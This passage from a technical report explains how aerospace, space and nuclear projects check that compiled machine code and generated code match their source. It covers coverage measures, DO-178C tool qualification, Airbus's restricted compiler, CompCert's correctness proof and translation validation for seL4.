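The perfect score for MC/DC is somewhat generous, because Chilenski and Kurtz also counted a fault as detected if the tests didn't take the paths that MC/DC requires for the correct expression. In one example, they counted replacing "A" with "not A" as a detected fault, even though the faulty program gives the correct output on all four tests, which set A, B and C to all false, false-true-true, true-false-false and all true. By the same standard, those tests also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program, so a tool that analyzed only the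 faulty code would report no gap in coverage.

The planted mistakes were also all ones that a programmer might make. The study shows that object-code coverage is a weaker check on the logic of the source, but it doesn't show which measure better exposes a compiler's errors.

For most code the two measures agree. Chilenski and Kurtz found them equivalent for decisions with one or two conditions, provided the compiler uses short-circuit evaluation and the coverage tool recognizes every decision. Most logical expressions in the 1995 sample of Level A software were that simple. The measures differ more often in complex expressions. Branch coverage needs as many tests as MC/DC for 75 percent of expressions with three conditions, but for only 12 percent of those with six.

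The measures can also differ when the object code has no branch at all. One of AdaCore's samples contains these lines:

```
Par_30 := I;
if Par_32 then
   Par_30 := I + J;
end if;
```

The compiler turned them into four instructions. The program always adds I and J, checks `Par_32`, uses a "select" instruction to keep either I or the sum, and returns. The source has an `if` but the object code has no branch, which is the reverse of the `Shift_Left` example. One test executes all four instructions, and a branch coverage tool has no branches to measure, so object code coverage would not reveal that the tests never tried the other value of `Par_32`. Decision coverage on the source would require both values.

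A company that measures coverage only on the object code therefore has to do extra analysis to make up for what the tool can't detect. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook*, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) advise finding out which path each test took through a decision, because showing that each condition was once true and once false isn't enough.

### Languages in which the compiler adds more

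Object-oriented languages such as C++ and Java leave more of the work to the compiler. In Java, a programmer can put code in a `finally` block, which should run however a function ends. Chilenski and Kurtz compiled a small function with one such block and three exits. In one version, the compiler put the block in a separate routine and added a jump to it at each exit. In another, it copied the block to each exit and left some instructions that could never run. A tester who covered the block once in the source might have run only one of the three copies.

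C++ has a similar problem. If a programmer doesn't specify how to copy an object, the compiler generates a routine that copies its contents piece by piece. An object that manages its own block of memory needs a routine that also allocates new memory for the copy, and without one the program may crash. A reviewer reading the source would have to notice that this routine is missing.

Object-oriented programs also use tables of addresses to choose which version of a function to call at run time. These tables don't appear in the source, so source coverage can't show whether the tests have used every entry.

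For these reasons, Chilenski and Kurtz recommended that projects using such features measure coverage on both source and object code, or extend source-to-object traceability to Levels B and C. DO-178C came out four years later and kept objective 9 for Level A only, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms.

### Automating the comparison

Engineers usually compare the samples with their source by hand, which Morton describes as difficult and expensive. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) present RTT-STO, a tool that automates much of this comparison. They developed it to verify an Airbus avionic control system, and the certification authorities accepted the process for Level A. The tool's maker, Verified Systems International, says on its *RTT-STO* page that the tool works on unmodified programs in C and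 assembly. It can therefore examine the actual application rather than samples.

RTT-STO starts with the control flow graph of each function, a diagram in which each box is a run of instructions without jumps and each arrow is a possible path from one box to another. It builds one graph from the source and one from the object code, then tries to prove that they have the same shape, with each box and arrow in one matching exactly one in the other.

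For a function that only adds two numbers, both graphs consist of a single box, so they match. For `Shift_Left`, the source graph has one box, but the object-code graph starts with a comparison that leads to two different boxes, so the graphs can't match and an engineer has to look at the difference. Compilers can also cause a mismatch by adding a default case to a `switch` statement that already covers every possible value.

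The rule covers side effects as well as branches, so matching graphs aren't enough. An instruction that writes to the wrong place in memory doesn't change the graph's shape, and neither does a call to a hidden library function in the middle of a box. RTT-STO therefore also works out where the program keeps its variables and checks where the program writes to memory.

The tool is meant to flag all untraceable code, though it may also flag harmless code. Engineers then only have to study the places where it couldn't find a match. This is much less work than reading the whole listing, but they depend on the tool to flag the right places.

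### When samples stand for the application

A study like AdaCore's applies to a project's own software only if the compiler translates that software the same way it translated the samples. The project must use the same compiler version and options, and its coding standard must allow only constructs the study covered. Morton adds that someone has to check this again when the software is finished, because programmers may have used constructs that weren't in the samples.

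This ties the project to an old compiler. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that a new version, or even a changed option, can invalidate earlier tests and coverage analyses. According to Morton, companies often cite the cost of repeating this work as a reason not to update, even when the old version has potential problems. So a project may keep using a compiler with known bugs that its developers have since fixed. Its engineers can at least look up those bugs and avoid the code that triggers them, which they can't do for undiscovered bugs in a new version.

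Even with identical settings, a compiler may treat a construct differently depending on what surrounds it. AdaCore found that the code for a `case` statement depends on the values in it, and that the compiler fills some arrays in advance and others while the program runs. Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* recommends placing each construct in the different contexts where it can appear. The 11 AdaCore samples that combined features, such as an `if` inside a loop, revealed no new kind of untraceable code. That is reassuring for simple combinations, but the sample is small, and Csmith found its bugs with far more unusual combinations. A strict coding standard reduces the number of combinations, and Airbus has gone further by restricting some of its code to a small set of patterns.

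### Code with the right shape and the wrong result

Traceability analysis looks for code that the compiler added and is much less suited to finding mistakes in code that belongs there. The Ubuntu version of GCC that evaluated 1 > 255 as true added no branch and no call, so the graphs of the source and the object code would have matched. The compiler that emptied the watchdog function added nothing either. An engineer reading that listing would probably notice the missing read and write, but a search for unexpected jumps and calls would find none.

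AdaCore's samples show how much a compiler can change a calculation without changing the structure around it. In one sample with two nested loops, each pass of the inner loop adds the same two numbers to a total. The compiler moved the addition out of the inner loop, which remains in the object code but only counts its passes. Before either loop starts, the object code adds the two numbers and multiplies the sum by the number of inner passes. It then adds this product to the total once for each pass of the outer loop.

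The result is correct, and AdaCore judged the code equivalent to what the compiler produces for the separate features. But the source contains no multiplication. Its inner loop runs from 0 to `Par_13`, which makes `Par_13` + 1 passes, so the compiler had to multiply by `Par_13` + 1. If it had multiplied by `Par_13` instead, the object code would still have two nested loops with the same branches in the same places. An engineer would have to work through the arithmetic instruction by instruction to find the error.

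A test would find it easily, since almost any input would give the wrong total. To catch this kind of error, Level A teams depend mainly on the requirements-based tests they already run on the executable. Those tests can still miss a miscompilation that affects only a few inputs, so some teams also want a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies.

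## Code generators: approving the tool or checking its output

The practices described so far treat the compiler as untrusted and check what it produces. A company can also collect evidence about a tool and then skip some of the checks on its output. Flight software teams rarely do this for compilers, but they do it for code generators, which work one step earlier. An engineer draws a model of the system, such as a diagram in which the altitude and the number 2500 feed into a "greater than" block. The generator uses fixed rules to turn the diagram into source code, which then goes to an ordinary compiler.

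MISRA (2025), a consortium that writes guidelines for embedded software, compares code generation to compilation because both translate a program into a lower-level form. But generators often do more than compilers. *Guidebook on Model-Based Software Engineering and Auto-Generated Code* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Schumann and colleagues, 2018), written for NASA, notes that a C compiler produces only a few instructions for each line, while a generator may produce an entire algorithm, such as a table lookup, from a single block. It also warns that generators have many options and can contain substantially more bugs than compilers.

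### When a tool needs qualification

A company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a check that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. For example, suppose a generator writes the line `Warning := Altitude > 2500;`. The company doesn't have to qualify the generator if an engineer reviews this line against its requirement, as for handwritten code, but it does if it wants to skip the review. According to DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the purpose of qualification is to provide at least as much confidence as the work that the tool replaces.

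Companies usually leave compilers unqualified because a Level A team already verifies the compiler's output and qualification would be very hard. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* that Airbus buys its compiler and doesn't know its inner workings well enough to qualify it. Years of successful use by other customers would not be enough to qualify it for software this critical.

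### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sets out three criteria for deciding how much evidence a tool needs. A companion document from the same revision, DO-330, lists the objectives for each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains how the criteria and the software's own level combine:

| Criterion | What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
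|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the company also relies on the tool to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error in the work that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how the company uses its results. For example, a tool might search source code for possible divisions by zero. If it only replaces an engineer's search of the same code, criterion 3 applies. If the company also drops some tests because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies, and a Level A project needs TQL-4. Pothon suggests that a company could start at TQL-5 and keep records. If, over time, the other checks never find anything, the company can use the records to support a move to TQL-4 and then drop those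 checks.

A code generator falls under criterion 1, and Pothon considers it perhaps the only kind of tool that does in practice, along with similar tools that generate configuration data. At TQL-1, the work on the generator resembles the work on flight software:

1. The company that will use the generator writes down what it needs the generator to do.
2. The generator's developers write detailed requirements that cover every function, including functions this user doesn't need. These include all the rules for translating models into source code, and how the generator should respond to faulty input so that it doesn't produce wrong code.
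3. The developers design and write the generator, review each product along the way, test the generator against its requirements and measure structural coverage.
4. They also test every outside routine that the generator calls, such as those for managing files or allocating memory. Only TQL-1 requires this.
5. The user installs the generator on the computers where it will run, and tests whether it meets the project's needs there.

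Bedin França and colleagues compare the effort to that of developing the flight control software itself. However, DO-330 omits one Level A duty, tracing the generator's own object code to its source, and has the rules about outside routines instead. TQL-5 is far less demanding. A user can meet it by showing that the tool does what the project needs, without any information from the tool's developer.

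If a company qualifies its code generator to TQL-1, it can skip most of the checks on the generated source code, including whether the code complies with the low-level requirements. It still has to confirm that the generator processed every input file, and to analyze running time and stack use after generating the code. It may also be able to test the generator's output on a representative set of models, once, during qualification, instead of testing each new version of the program against its low-level requirements. Pothon notes that the company then has to show that these tests are equivalent to the ones they replace.

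Other industries apply the same idea differently. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, a company asks whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely something else is to catch it. The answers determine the tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A carmaker that thoroughly tests its compiled software can therefore argue that its compiler belongs at TCL1. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, classifies tools by what they do. T1 tools, such as text editors, generate no part of the executable. T2 tools, such as those that measure test coverage, can miss errors but can't create them. T3 tools, such as compilers and code generators, can put errors into the executable, and they stay in T3 however well the company tests their output.

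### Airbus: a qualified generator and a restricted compiler

Airbus qualifies its generator and restricts its compiler. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, describe the process as it stood in 2012, using a program that closely resembles real flight control software. It has five main steps:

1. Engineers draw the flight control laws on about 3,600 sheets in SCADE, a graphical language. Each sheet connects symbols, such as an addition or a filter, and the whole program uses only 145 different symbols.
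2. Programmers write the code for each symbol by hand, once, as a C macro. A macro is a named piece of code that the compiler copies in wherever the name appears. The shortest of these macros have fewer than ten lines and the longest more than 100.
3. A generator that Airbus developed and qualified for Level A turns each sheet into a C function. The function is simply a list of macros, in an order that respects the connections on the sheet.
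4. The purchased compiler translates the C code with optimization forbidden.
5. An automatic check compares the object code of every symbol with patterns that engineers have already tested for that symbol.

Forbidding optimization makes the last step possible. A symbol that adds two numbers, for example, compiles to this pattern:

```
lfd   f3, 8(r1)      load the first number from memory
lfd   f4, 16(r1)     load the second number
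fadd  f5, f4, f3     add them
stfd  f5, 24(r1)     store the result in memory
```

An optimizing compiler could often reduce this to the `fadd` instruction alone, because the previous symbols may already have left both numbers in registers and the next symbol may be able to take the result from there. Elsewhere in the program, one of the numbers might have to come from memory. The object code for an addition would then depend on the symbols around it, so testing one copy would provide little evidence about the others. Without optimization, each symbol has only one or a few patterns.

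Engineers test these patterns with MC/DC. Because each generated function is a chain of tested patterns, Airbus can claim coverage for all the generated code without measuring it again on every sheet. The automatic check covers every copy of a symbol in the real application, whereas AdaCore's study looked at samples.

### Why patterns cost less than sheets

The program has about 25 times as many sheets as symbols, but the larger saving comes from the fact that engineers revise the flight control laws frequently and the symbol library much less often. If Airbus builds the program ten times without changing the library, engineers verify the patterns for 145 symbols once instead of verifying the object code of 3,600 sheets ten times. According to Bedin França and colleagues, a program of a million lines has to be coded and verified within a few days, which leaves little or no time for manual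 work.

The fixed patterns also help with timing analysis. The tool that computes the longest running time sometimes needs a hint, such as that a table index always lies between 0 and 9. In one example, the hint applies to the instruction 20 bytes after the start of a symbol's code. Since that instruction is in the same place in every copy of the pattern, a program can attach all the hints automatically.

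Matching patterns can't show that the whole program is right. Each copy of the addition symbol reads and writes its own memory locations, so the pattern could be correct while the program adds the wrong two numbers. Airbus therefore also runs integration tests on the actual flight computer. A mistake in a macro would appear everywhere engineers use its symbol, so it is worthwhile to test each macro very thoroughly.

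The approach depends on restrictions at every stage. Airbus doesn't use SCADE's state machines and keeps conditional statements inside the symbols. Part of the program is handwritten and doesn't fit the scheme. The restrictions also make the software slower. In an earlier experiment with about 2,500 files, Bedin França and colleagues found that full optimization with the same compiler would have reduced the computed longest running time by 18.4 percent. Airbus therefore also evaluated CompCert, whose proof of correctness might make some optimization acceptable.

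### Two ways to trust generated source code

Companies can buy a generator instead of developing their own. SCADE comes with a generator called KCG, which Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues list as qualified up to Level A and the strictest category for cars. A company that uses it at Level A relies on TQL-1 evidence about how the vendor developed and tested the tool, and adds its own evidence that the tool suits the project. Engineers then review the SCADE model instead of the generated C.

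MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink, takes a different approach. Its generator, Embedded Coder, turns Simulink models into C, and a second tool, Simulink Code Inspector, compares the C with the model. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* (2017) explains that the comparison runs in both directions. For the altitude model, the inspector would first check that the code correctly implements the "greater than" block. It would then look for code that matches nothing in the model, such as an extra line that switches the warning off. It reports each discrepancy with the line of code and the related part of the model.

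With this arrangement, the company qualifies the inspector and can leave the generator unqualified. Because the inspector can miss an error but can't introduce one, DO-178C requires only TQL-5 even at Level A, provided that the company doesn't use the results to drop other kinds of checks. TQL-5 requires much less evidence than qualifying KCG does. However, the company has to run the inspector on every new version of the code, and the inspector supports only some of Simulink's features. A compatibility checker first confirms that the model uses only those features.

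An inspector is also of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. If both tools misinterpret a block in the same way, the inspector will approve the wrong code. According to Pothon, DO-330's advice on this problem includes using separate development teams or different technical approaches, and looking for libraries that both tools share. The advice is relevant here because the same company makes both tools. A user also has to check that the inspector covers every objective the generated code must meet.

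In *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, NASA researchers Denney and Fischer propose a third approach, which is to generate a safety proof and explanatory documentation for each program, with links between all three. Like the inspector, this approach provides evidence about a particular program and makes it less important to trust the generator.

All these approaches end at the source code, so a Level A project still has to check the compiler's output.

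### What NASA requires

NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2, include a requirement on generated source code called SWE-146. Under NASA's *SWE-146*, a project manager must define:

- how the project will verify and validate the generator
- how it will control versions of the generator, the models, the generated code and any changes to that code
- where the project may use generated code, and the limits on its use
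- how the project will verify and validate the generated code
- how it will compare the actual use of generated code with the plan
- what policies and procedures apply to manual changes

An early version of NASA's requirement told projects only to verify and validate generated code. Revision C added that they must use the same standards and processes as for handwritten code, and revision D, published in March 2022, kept that wording. This is stricter than DO-178C, which lets a qualified generator replace much of the review. One likely reason is that the generators NASA uses are typically unqualified, as Denney and Fischer point out in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software*. Their output isn't guaranteed to be correct, so it still needs full testing.

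Applying the same process to both kinds of code is hard because generated code can be almost unreadable. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues give the example of a variable called `altitude_0127` that might have nothing to do with the altitude in the model. They conclude that people cannot and should not review such code manually. But in their survey of people who had worked on projects of this kind, 43 percent of the 74 who answered the question said their projects reviewed generated code manually.

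Jackson and Henry's *Orion GN&C Model Based Development* describes how a team wrote guidance and navigation software for the first test flight of NASA's Orion capsule. The team had generated more than 60,000 lines of code by the critical design review. It treated the Simulink diagrams as the source and inspected them rigorously. It looked at the generated code for efficiency but did not formally inspect it. The team also wrote 155 modelling standards and guidelines, with 68 automatic checks, and ran every unit test on both the model and the generated code.

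Full coverage of the model didn't guarantee full coverage of the generated code. The generator removed paths that the program could never take and added protection against integer overflow. Some blocks that Simulink treated as single units became code with branches. The same problem arises one step later, between source code and object code.

### Generated code in flight: LADEE

NASA launched LADEE, a small spacecraft, in September 2013 to study the thin atmosphere and dust around the Moon. Engineers designed its main control functions in Simulink and generated C code from the models. Programmers wrote other parts by hand, such as the code for telemetry and hardware communication, and the team reused existing NASA software for much of the rest.

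The LADEE team ran automatic analysis on all the handwritten and generated code. Gundy-Burlet reports in *Validation and Verification of LADEE Models and Software* that about 1,150 hours of formal inspection found roughly 750 defects, or about 0.65 per hour. Engineers also took the software, on a portable copy of the flight computer, to the sites where other teams were building the instruments. Where they skipped this step, they found critical defects later, when they assembled the spacecraft.

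A few defects still reached space. Gundy-Burlet, in *The Use of Standards on the LADEE Mission*, describes three problems:

- Right after activation, the fault management system shut down all the reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft. The team had read a document incorrectly and treated a warning flag as an error flag.
- The star tracker, which works out the spacecraft's orientation, delivered its results late when the Earth or the Moon was near. The team had to upload new software twice to ignore the late and corrupted data.
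- The spacecraft restarted unexpectedly because programmers had used the wrong kind of lock in code that handled interrupts from the laser communication system.

Gundy-Burlet doesn't blame the code generator for any of these. The first two came from wrong assumptions about the hardware, and even a perfect generator would have translated those assumptions faithfully. The mission succeeded, and the team found no more software defects after it uploaded a corrected version.

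### A correct translation of a faulty model

If an engineer types 250 instead of 2500 feet as the warning threshold in the altitude model, a qualified generator will write 250 in the source code. Pothon stresses that a generator should not be used to verify a model, because qualification only gives confidence that the code contains what is in the model. ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same tests on the model and the code and compare the results. This would also miss the error, because both would switch the warning on above 250 feet. People have to find it by checking the model against the high-level requirements, or by testing with expected results that come from those requirements.

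Evidence from NASA suggests that such errors are common. In the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, 83 percent of respondents had found bugs in models and 60 percent had found them in generated code. The guide also covers a mission whose software combined handwritten code with two kinds of generated code. One generator used diagrams of the software's states and produced program logic. Other generators used dictionaries of commands and telemetry, and produced only data structures. The table shows the average number of bug fixes in the main C files that were new for the mission:

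| Origin of the file | Fixes per file | Fixes per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 3.55 | 22.4 |
| Generated from state diagrams | 3.73 | 14.8 |
| Generated from dictionaries | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The files generated from dictionaries needed by far the fewest fixes, but they were also the simplest. The generated files that contained logic needed about as many fixes per file as handwritten ones, and somewhat fewer per line. The bug reports didn't give root causes, so these numbers don't separate errors in the models from errors in the generators. The comparison also includes only 15 new files generated from state diagrams.

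### Changed tools and hand-edited code

Evidence about one version of a generator may not apply to the next. Under DO-330, a company can reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment stay the same and the new project doesn't need a stricter level. If only the environment changes, for example when the company buys new workstations, the user can assess the effect without the developer's help. A change to the tool itself requires an analysis of what to verify again. NASA's handbook recommends that projects validate every version of a generator they use.

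A code generator's settings also affect the code it produces. The Orion team chose most of its settings by trial and error, because engineers often couldn't tell what a setting would do until they had generated the code and compared the results. The team also needed a feature that first appeared in the 2010b release of Simulink, and had to work around many incompatibilities.

Keeping an old version can be difficult. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues warn that a new version may be unable to read old models, while the old version may need an operating system that is no longer safe to use. For space missions, which can last many years, they recommend choosing a fixed set of tools early and considering virtual machines to run old software on newer computers.

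Hand-edited code raises a different problem, because evidence about a generator covers only the code it produced. If a programmer changes 2500 to 3000 in the generated file, the code no longer matches the model, and the change disappears without warning the next time someone generates the code. NASA's rules allow such edits, but its handbook advises projects that expect to make them to plan how to track each edit and carry it into the next version. The handbook also cites a lesson from the International Space Station, where uncontrolled use of a generator called MatrixX could cause serious problems, and manual changes could make them worse. A third of respondents to the survey question said their projects had edited generated code by hand after the development phase.

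### Use outside the qualified scope

Pothon explains that qualification applies to a specific system, whose certification plan must state how the company intends to use the tool. A company therefore can't buy a generator that is already qualified for every use. Vendors can supply most of the evidence, and some sell kits with documents and tests for customers to run, but the company has to show for each project that the evidence applies. A company may qualify only some of a tool's functions if it shows that the others can't interfere with them. It can't rely on the qualification if an engineer later uses one of the unqualified functions.

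MISRA warns that certain modelling features, configuration settings or generator faults can result in C code with undefined behavior. An optimizing compiler may then remove a check that was present in both the model and the generated code, just as GCC removed a check from the Linux kernel. MISRA therefore publishes rules restricting which modelling features engineers use, and recommends also applying its C rules to the generated code.

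## Proving or checking that machine code matches its source

Tests on the finished executable can miss a miscompilation that affects only a few inputs. Engineers can address this by proving in advance that a compiler translates every program correctly, or by checking each executable that an ordinary compiler produces. Engineers have a similar choice with code generators, between qualifying the tool and inspecting its output, but the evidence for these compiler methods is largely mathematical.

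### What CompCert's proof guarantees

CompCert, the C compiler in which Csmith found no optimization bugs, comes with a machine-checked proof about observable behavior. Leroy and colleagues define a program's behavior as whether and how it ends, together with an ordered record of its inputs and outputs. The record includes every read and write of a `volatile` variable, such as the watchdog register. It leaves out arithmetic and ordinary memory accesses, so the compiler can rearrange them.

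Let B(S) be the set of behaviors that C allows for a source program S, and B(M) the set of behaviors of the machine code M. If CompCert compiles S to M without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behavior, then

B(M) ⊆ B(S)

CompCert's developers have proved that compilation is correct, in the sense defined earlier, for every program the compiler accepts and every input. Testing can check this only for the programs and inputs that somebody tried.

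The theorem allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. If S has undefined behavior, the theorem guarantees only that the machine code matches the source up to the error. After that, the machine code may do anything.

Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that declares an array `t` with two elements and writes to a third, `t[2]`. The machine code might write to unused memory and finish normally, or it might overwrite the function's return address and continue from the wrong place. CompCert might also delete the write because the program never reads the array. The theorem permits all three outcomes, so anyone who relies on it needs separate evidence that the source has no undefined behavior.

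### How the proof works

CompCert translates a program in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. Leroy and colleagues proved 15 of these passes correct one at a time and then combined the results, since a chain of passes preserves behavior if each pass does.

The proof for a pass starts with a rule for when a state of the input program matches a state of the output program. For the altitude warning, the rule might be that the variable `altitude` holds the same number as register 3 and that both programs have reached corresponding points. The developers then show that whenever two programs in matching states continue, they read the same inputs, produce the same outputs, and arrive at matching states again. If this holds for every possible step, the programs will keep matching for as long as they run.

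Suppose a faulty pass translated the comparison with 2500 into `cmplwi`, which treats every number as positive. With an altitude of −10, the source would set the warning to false and the machine code would set it to true. The states would no longer match, so nobody could complete the proof. The developers would discover the fault before anyone used the compiler on a flight program.

The proof has far too many cases to work through on paper, so Leroy and colleagues wrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step. It took about 100,000 lines and six person-years. One drawback is slower code, because CompCert lacks some of GCC's optimizations, such as those for loops. On PowerPC and ARM processors, CompCert's code ran about 10 percent slower than GCC's at optimization level 1 and about 20 percent slower than GCC's at level 3.

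### What the proof leaves outside

The theorem connects a structured form of the C program with a structured form of the assembly. Several things lie outside it:

- **Preparing the source.** CompCert relies on an outside preprocessor, which expands macros and inserts header files. The developers have proved the parser correct, but not the type-checking that follows it.
- **Assembling and linking.** Outside tools turn the assembly into an executable.
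- **The descriptions of C and of the processor.** A proof based on a wrong description can be valid and still lead to wrong code, as with the missing limit in the PowerPC description.
- **Building CompCert itself.** Coq converts the proved compiler into a program in the language OCaml, and the ordinary OCaml compiler translates that program.
- **Time and memory.** The theorem doesn't cover stack use or running time, so it wouldn't rule out a timing leak like the one in ML-KEM.
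- **The hardware and the program's purpose.** A processor can be defective, and CompCert faithfully translates any mistake in the program itself.

Leroy and colleagues consider the unproved steps simple enough for conventional testing, since none of them optimizes anything. They also supply Valex, a tool that checks assembling and linking for PowerPC programs. It disassembles the finished executable and compares each function with CompCert's internal version of the assembly. It also checks that variables have the right initial values and that each name refers to the same address throughout the program.

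To address the step through OCaml, the developers experimented with running CompCert inside Coq. This is much slower, but they could use it to check selected compilations.

### Airbus's evaluation

Bedin França and colleagues measured what Airbus could gain from CompCert's optimization by compiling about 3,600 generated files, equivalent to a whole flight control program, and comparing the result with the unoptimized code from the company's usual compiler. The calculated worst-case execution time of the program's tasks fell by an average of 10.6 percent, and the code became 13.8 percent smaller. Most of the time saved came from keeping values in registers instead of storing them in memory after each symbol and loading them again.

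Sheets with average running times improved by 12.6 percent, but the slowest sheets improved by only 3.8 percent because many of them spend most of their time communicating with hardware. A few sheets became slower. The average gain is also well below the 18.4 percent that the usual compiler, which has no proof of correctness, achieved with full optimization in the earlier experiment.

Optimization also breaks the fixed patterns that Airbus's tests and timing hints depend on, because CompCert may reuse a result from one copy of a symbol in the next copy.

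CompCert's developers added annotations to deal with this. A programmer can add a line to the C code stating that the variable `i` lies between 0 and 9. In the proof, CompCert treats this line as if it printed the value of `i`. The compiler generates no instruction for the line, only a comment in the assembly naming the register that holds `i` at that point. The theorem guarantees that compilation preserves outputs and their order, and the annotation counts as an output, so the comment is guaranteed to name the right place. A simple script can then pass the hint to the timing tool.

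Airbus also considered putting annotations at the start and end of every symbol. The proof would then guarantee that the machine code enters and leaves the symbols in the right order with the right values. This might let engineers test one copy of a symbol and apply the result to the others, even when their instructions differ.

When Bedin França and colleagues published the evaluation in 2012, they had not settled whether this argument was good enough. They still needed a verification strategy at least as safe as the existing one, and it was unclear how DO-178 should apply to a compiler with a correctness proof. They expected that engineers could still trace the object code to the source, because CompCert's optimizations remove calculations but hardly change the branches.

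### Emergency generators in nuclear plants

MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert. The company makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators, which a nuclear plant may need for its control and cooling systems if the electrical grid fails. An electronic control unit keeps the engine stopped or running at the required speed. Its software combines handwritten C, C generated from SCADE models and some handwritten assembly.

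In a later paper written with MTU's engineers, Leroy and colleagues explain why the company replaced its conventional compiler. New bugs kept turning up in that compiler, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. When the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could pay for checks on whether newly discovered bugs affected it or pay to qualify a newer version, but found neither option satisfactory.

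MTU didn't try to qualify the whole chain from source to executable at once. It collected different evidence for each step:

| Step | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite for the few features that MTU's coding rules allow |
| Compiling | CompCert | The proof, supplemented by a public test suite |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Comparison with Valex, supplemented by the test suite and a record of successful use |

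The theorem requires source code without undefined behavior, so MTU also used Astrée, an analysis tool that can prove the code meets this condition. Astrée may raise false alarms, but its design ensures that it never misses an error of the kinds it covers. MTU qualified Astrée and Valex as well, because its case for CompCert depended on them.

Changing compilers required only one modification to the C code, partly because MTU already used only a small, simple part of the language. But programmers had to write assembly code for some interrupt handling that the old compiler had generated. CompCert's proof doesn't cover this assembly code.

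When MTU switched to CompCert, the calculated worst-case processor load fell by about 28 percent and stack use by about 40 percent. The gain came mainly from optimization, which MTU had turned off in the old compiler and would not have trusted in CompCert without the proof. The figures therefore don't show that CompCert optimizes better than the old compiler. MTU still ran all its tests on a simulator and found no compiler errors.

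### Checking one translation at a time: seL4

A proof like CompCert's applies to one compiler. Translation validation checks whether a particular executable matches its source, without verifying the compiler. A well-known use is on seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Researchers had proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification, but that proof assumed the compiler worked correctly.

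Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, aimed to remove this assumption for about 9,500 lines of C compiled with unmodified GCC. Kernel code sometimes does things that strict C doesn't allow. The existing proof gave such code a precise meaning, which might differ from its meaning in another compiler's proof, so they compared the executable with the same formal description of the C code used in the existing proof.

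The comparison has four steps:

1. One tool converts the formal description of each C function into a graph of simple operations on variables and memory.
2. A second tool works on the executable. It uses a detailed formal description of the ARM processor to derive what each function's instructions do, and proves that each derivation is right. It then converts the result into the same kind of graph.
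3. A search program looks for corresponding points in the two graphs. For a loop, it looks for a relationship between the variables and the registers that holds at the start of every pass.
4. Automatic solvers then check whether the two functions could ever behave differently. For a loop, they check that if the relationship holds at the start of one pass, it also holds at the start of the next.

The solvers don't run the functions on sample inputs. They treat the inputs as unknowns and search for values that would satisfy a formula. For the faulty altitude comparison, the question would be whether any 32-bit number *a* makes these two statements differ:

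- *a* is greater than 2500 when read as a signed number.
- *a* is greater than 2500 when read as an unsigned number.

A solver would find such a number, possibly −10. If a solver proves that none exists, the comparison is correct for all roughly four billion possible values.

At GCC's optimization level 1, the method handled every function that the earlier proof had covered. At level 2, it handled most of the kernel. The method can fail on correctly compiled code if GCC has rearranged a function so much that the search program can't match the graphs. When the method fails, an engineer can examine the function or compile it with less optimization.

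Like the earlier proof, the comparison excluded handwritten assembly and the `volatile` accesses that control hardware. It therefore would not have covered the watchdog function that one compiler reduced to a bare return. CompCert's theorem does cover `volatile` accesses, so it gives code that mainly communicates with hardware a guarantee that the seL4 comparison did not.

Translation validation doesn't require a new proof for each optimization, or even knowledge of how the compiler works. It also covers linking, because it starts from the finished executable. But someone has to run it again for each build, and it may fail when a project needs a release.

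The two approaches can also be combined. Bedin França and colleagues mention an optimization that reorders instructions, followed by a checker that compares the code before and after. The checker has been proved correct, so it rejects any wrong result even though the optimization has no proof.

*Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* describes FEVER, a project that explored a similar idea for aviation. The project sought a way to certify software under DO-178C by proof from the requirements down to the executable, using a formal description of an ARM processor based on work at Cambridge University. The hope was to greatly reduce testing for unmanned vehicles.

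### Comparing the memory chips at Sizewell B

Two decades before the seL4 work, engineers in Britain compared the machine code of a large safety-critical program with its source. The program was part of the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk that began supplying electricity in 1995. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, explains that the station has a primary protection system that uses software and a secondary one that uses analog circuits. Both shut down the reactor automatically when conditions reach safety limits.

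Welbourne reports in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that British regulators required evidence that the code in the computers matched the source. The operator, Nuclear Electric, therefore examined the contents of the programmable read-only memory chips (PROMs) that held the program. Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric described the method in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993).

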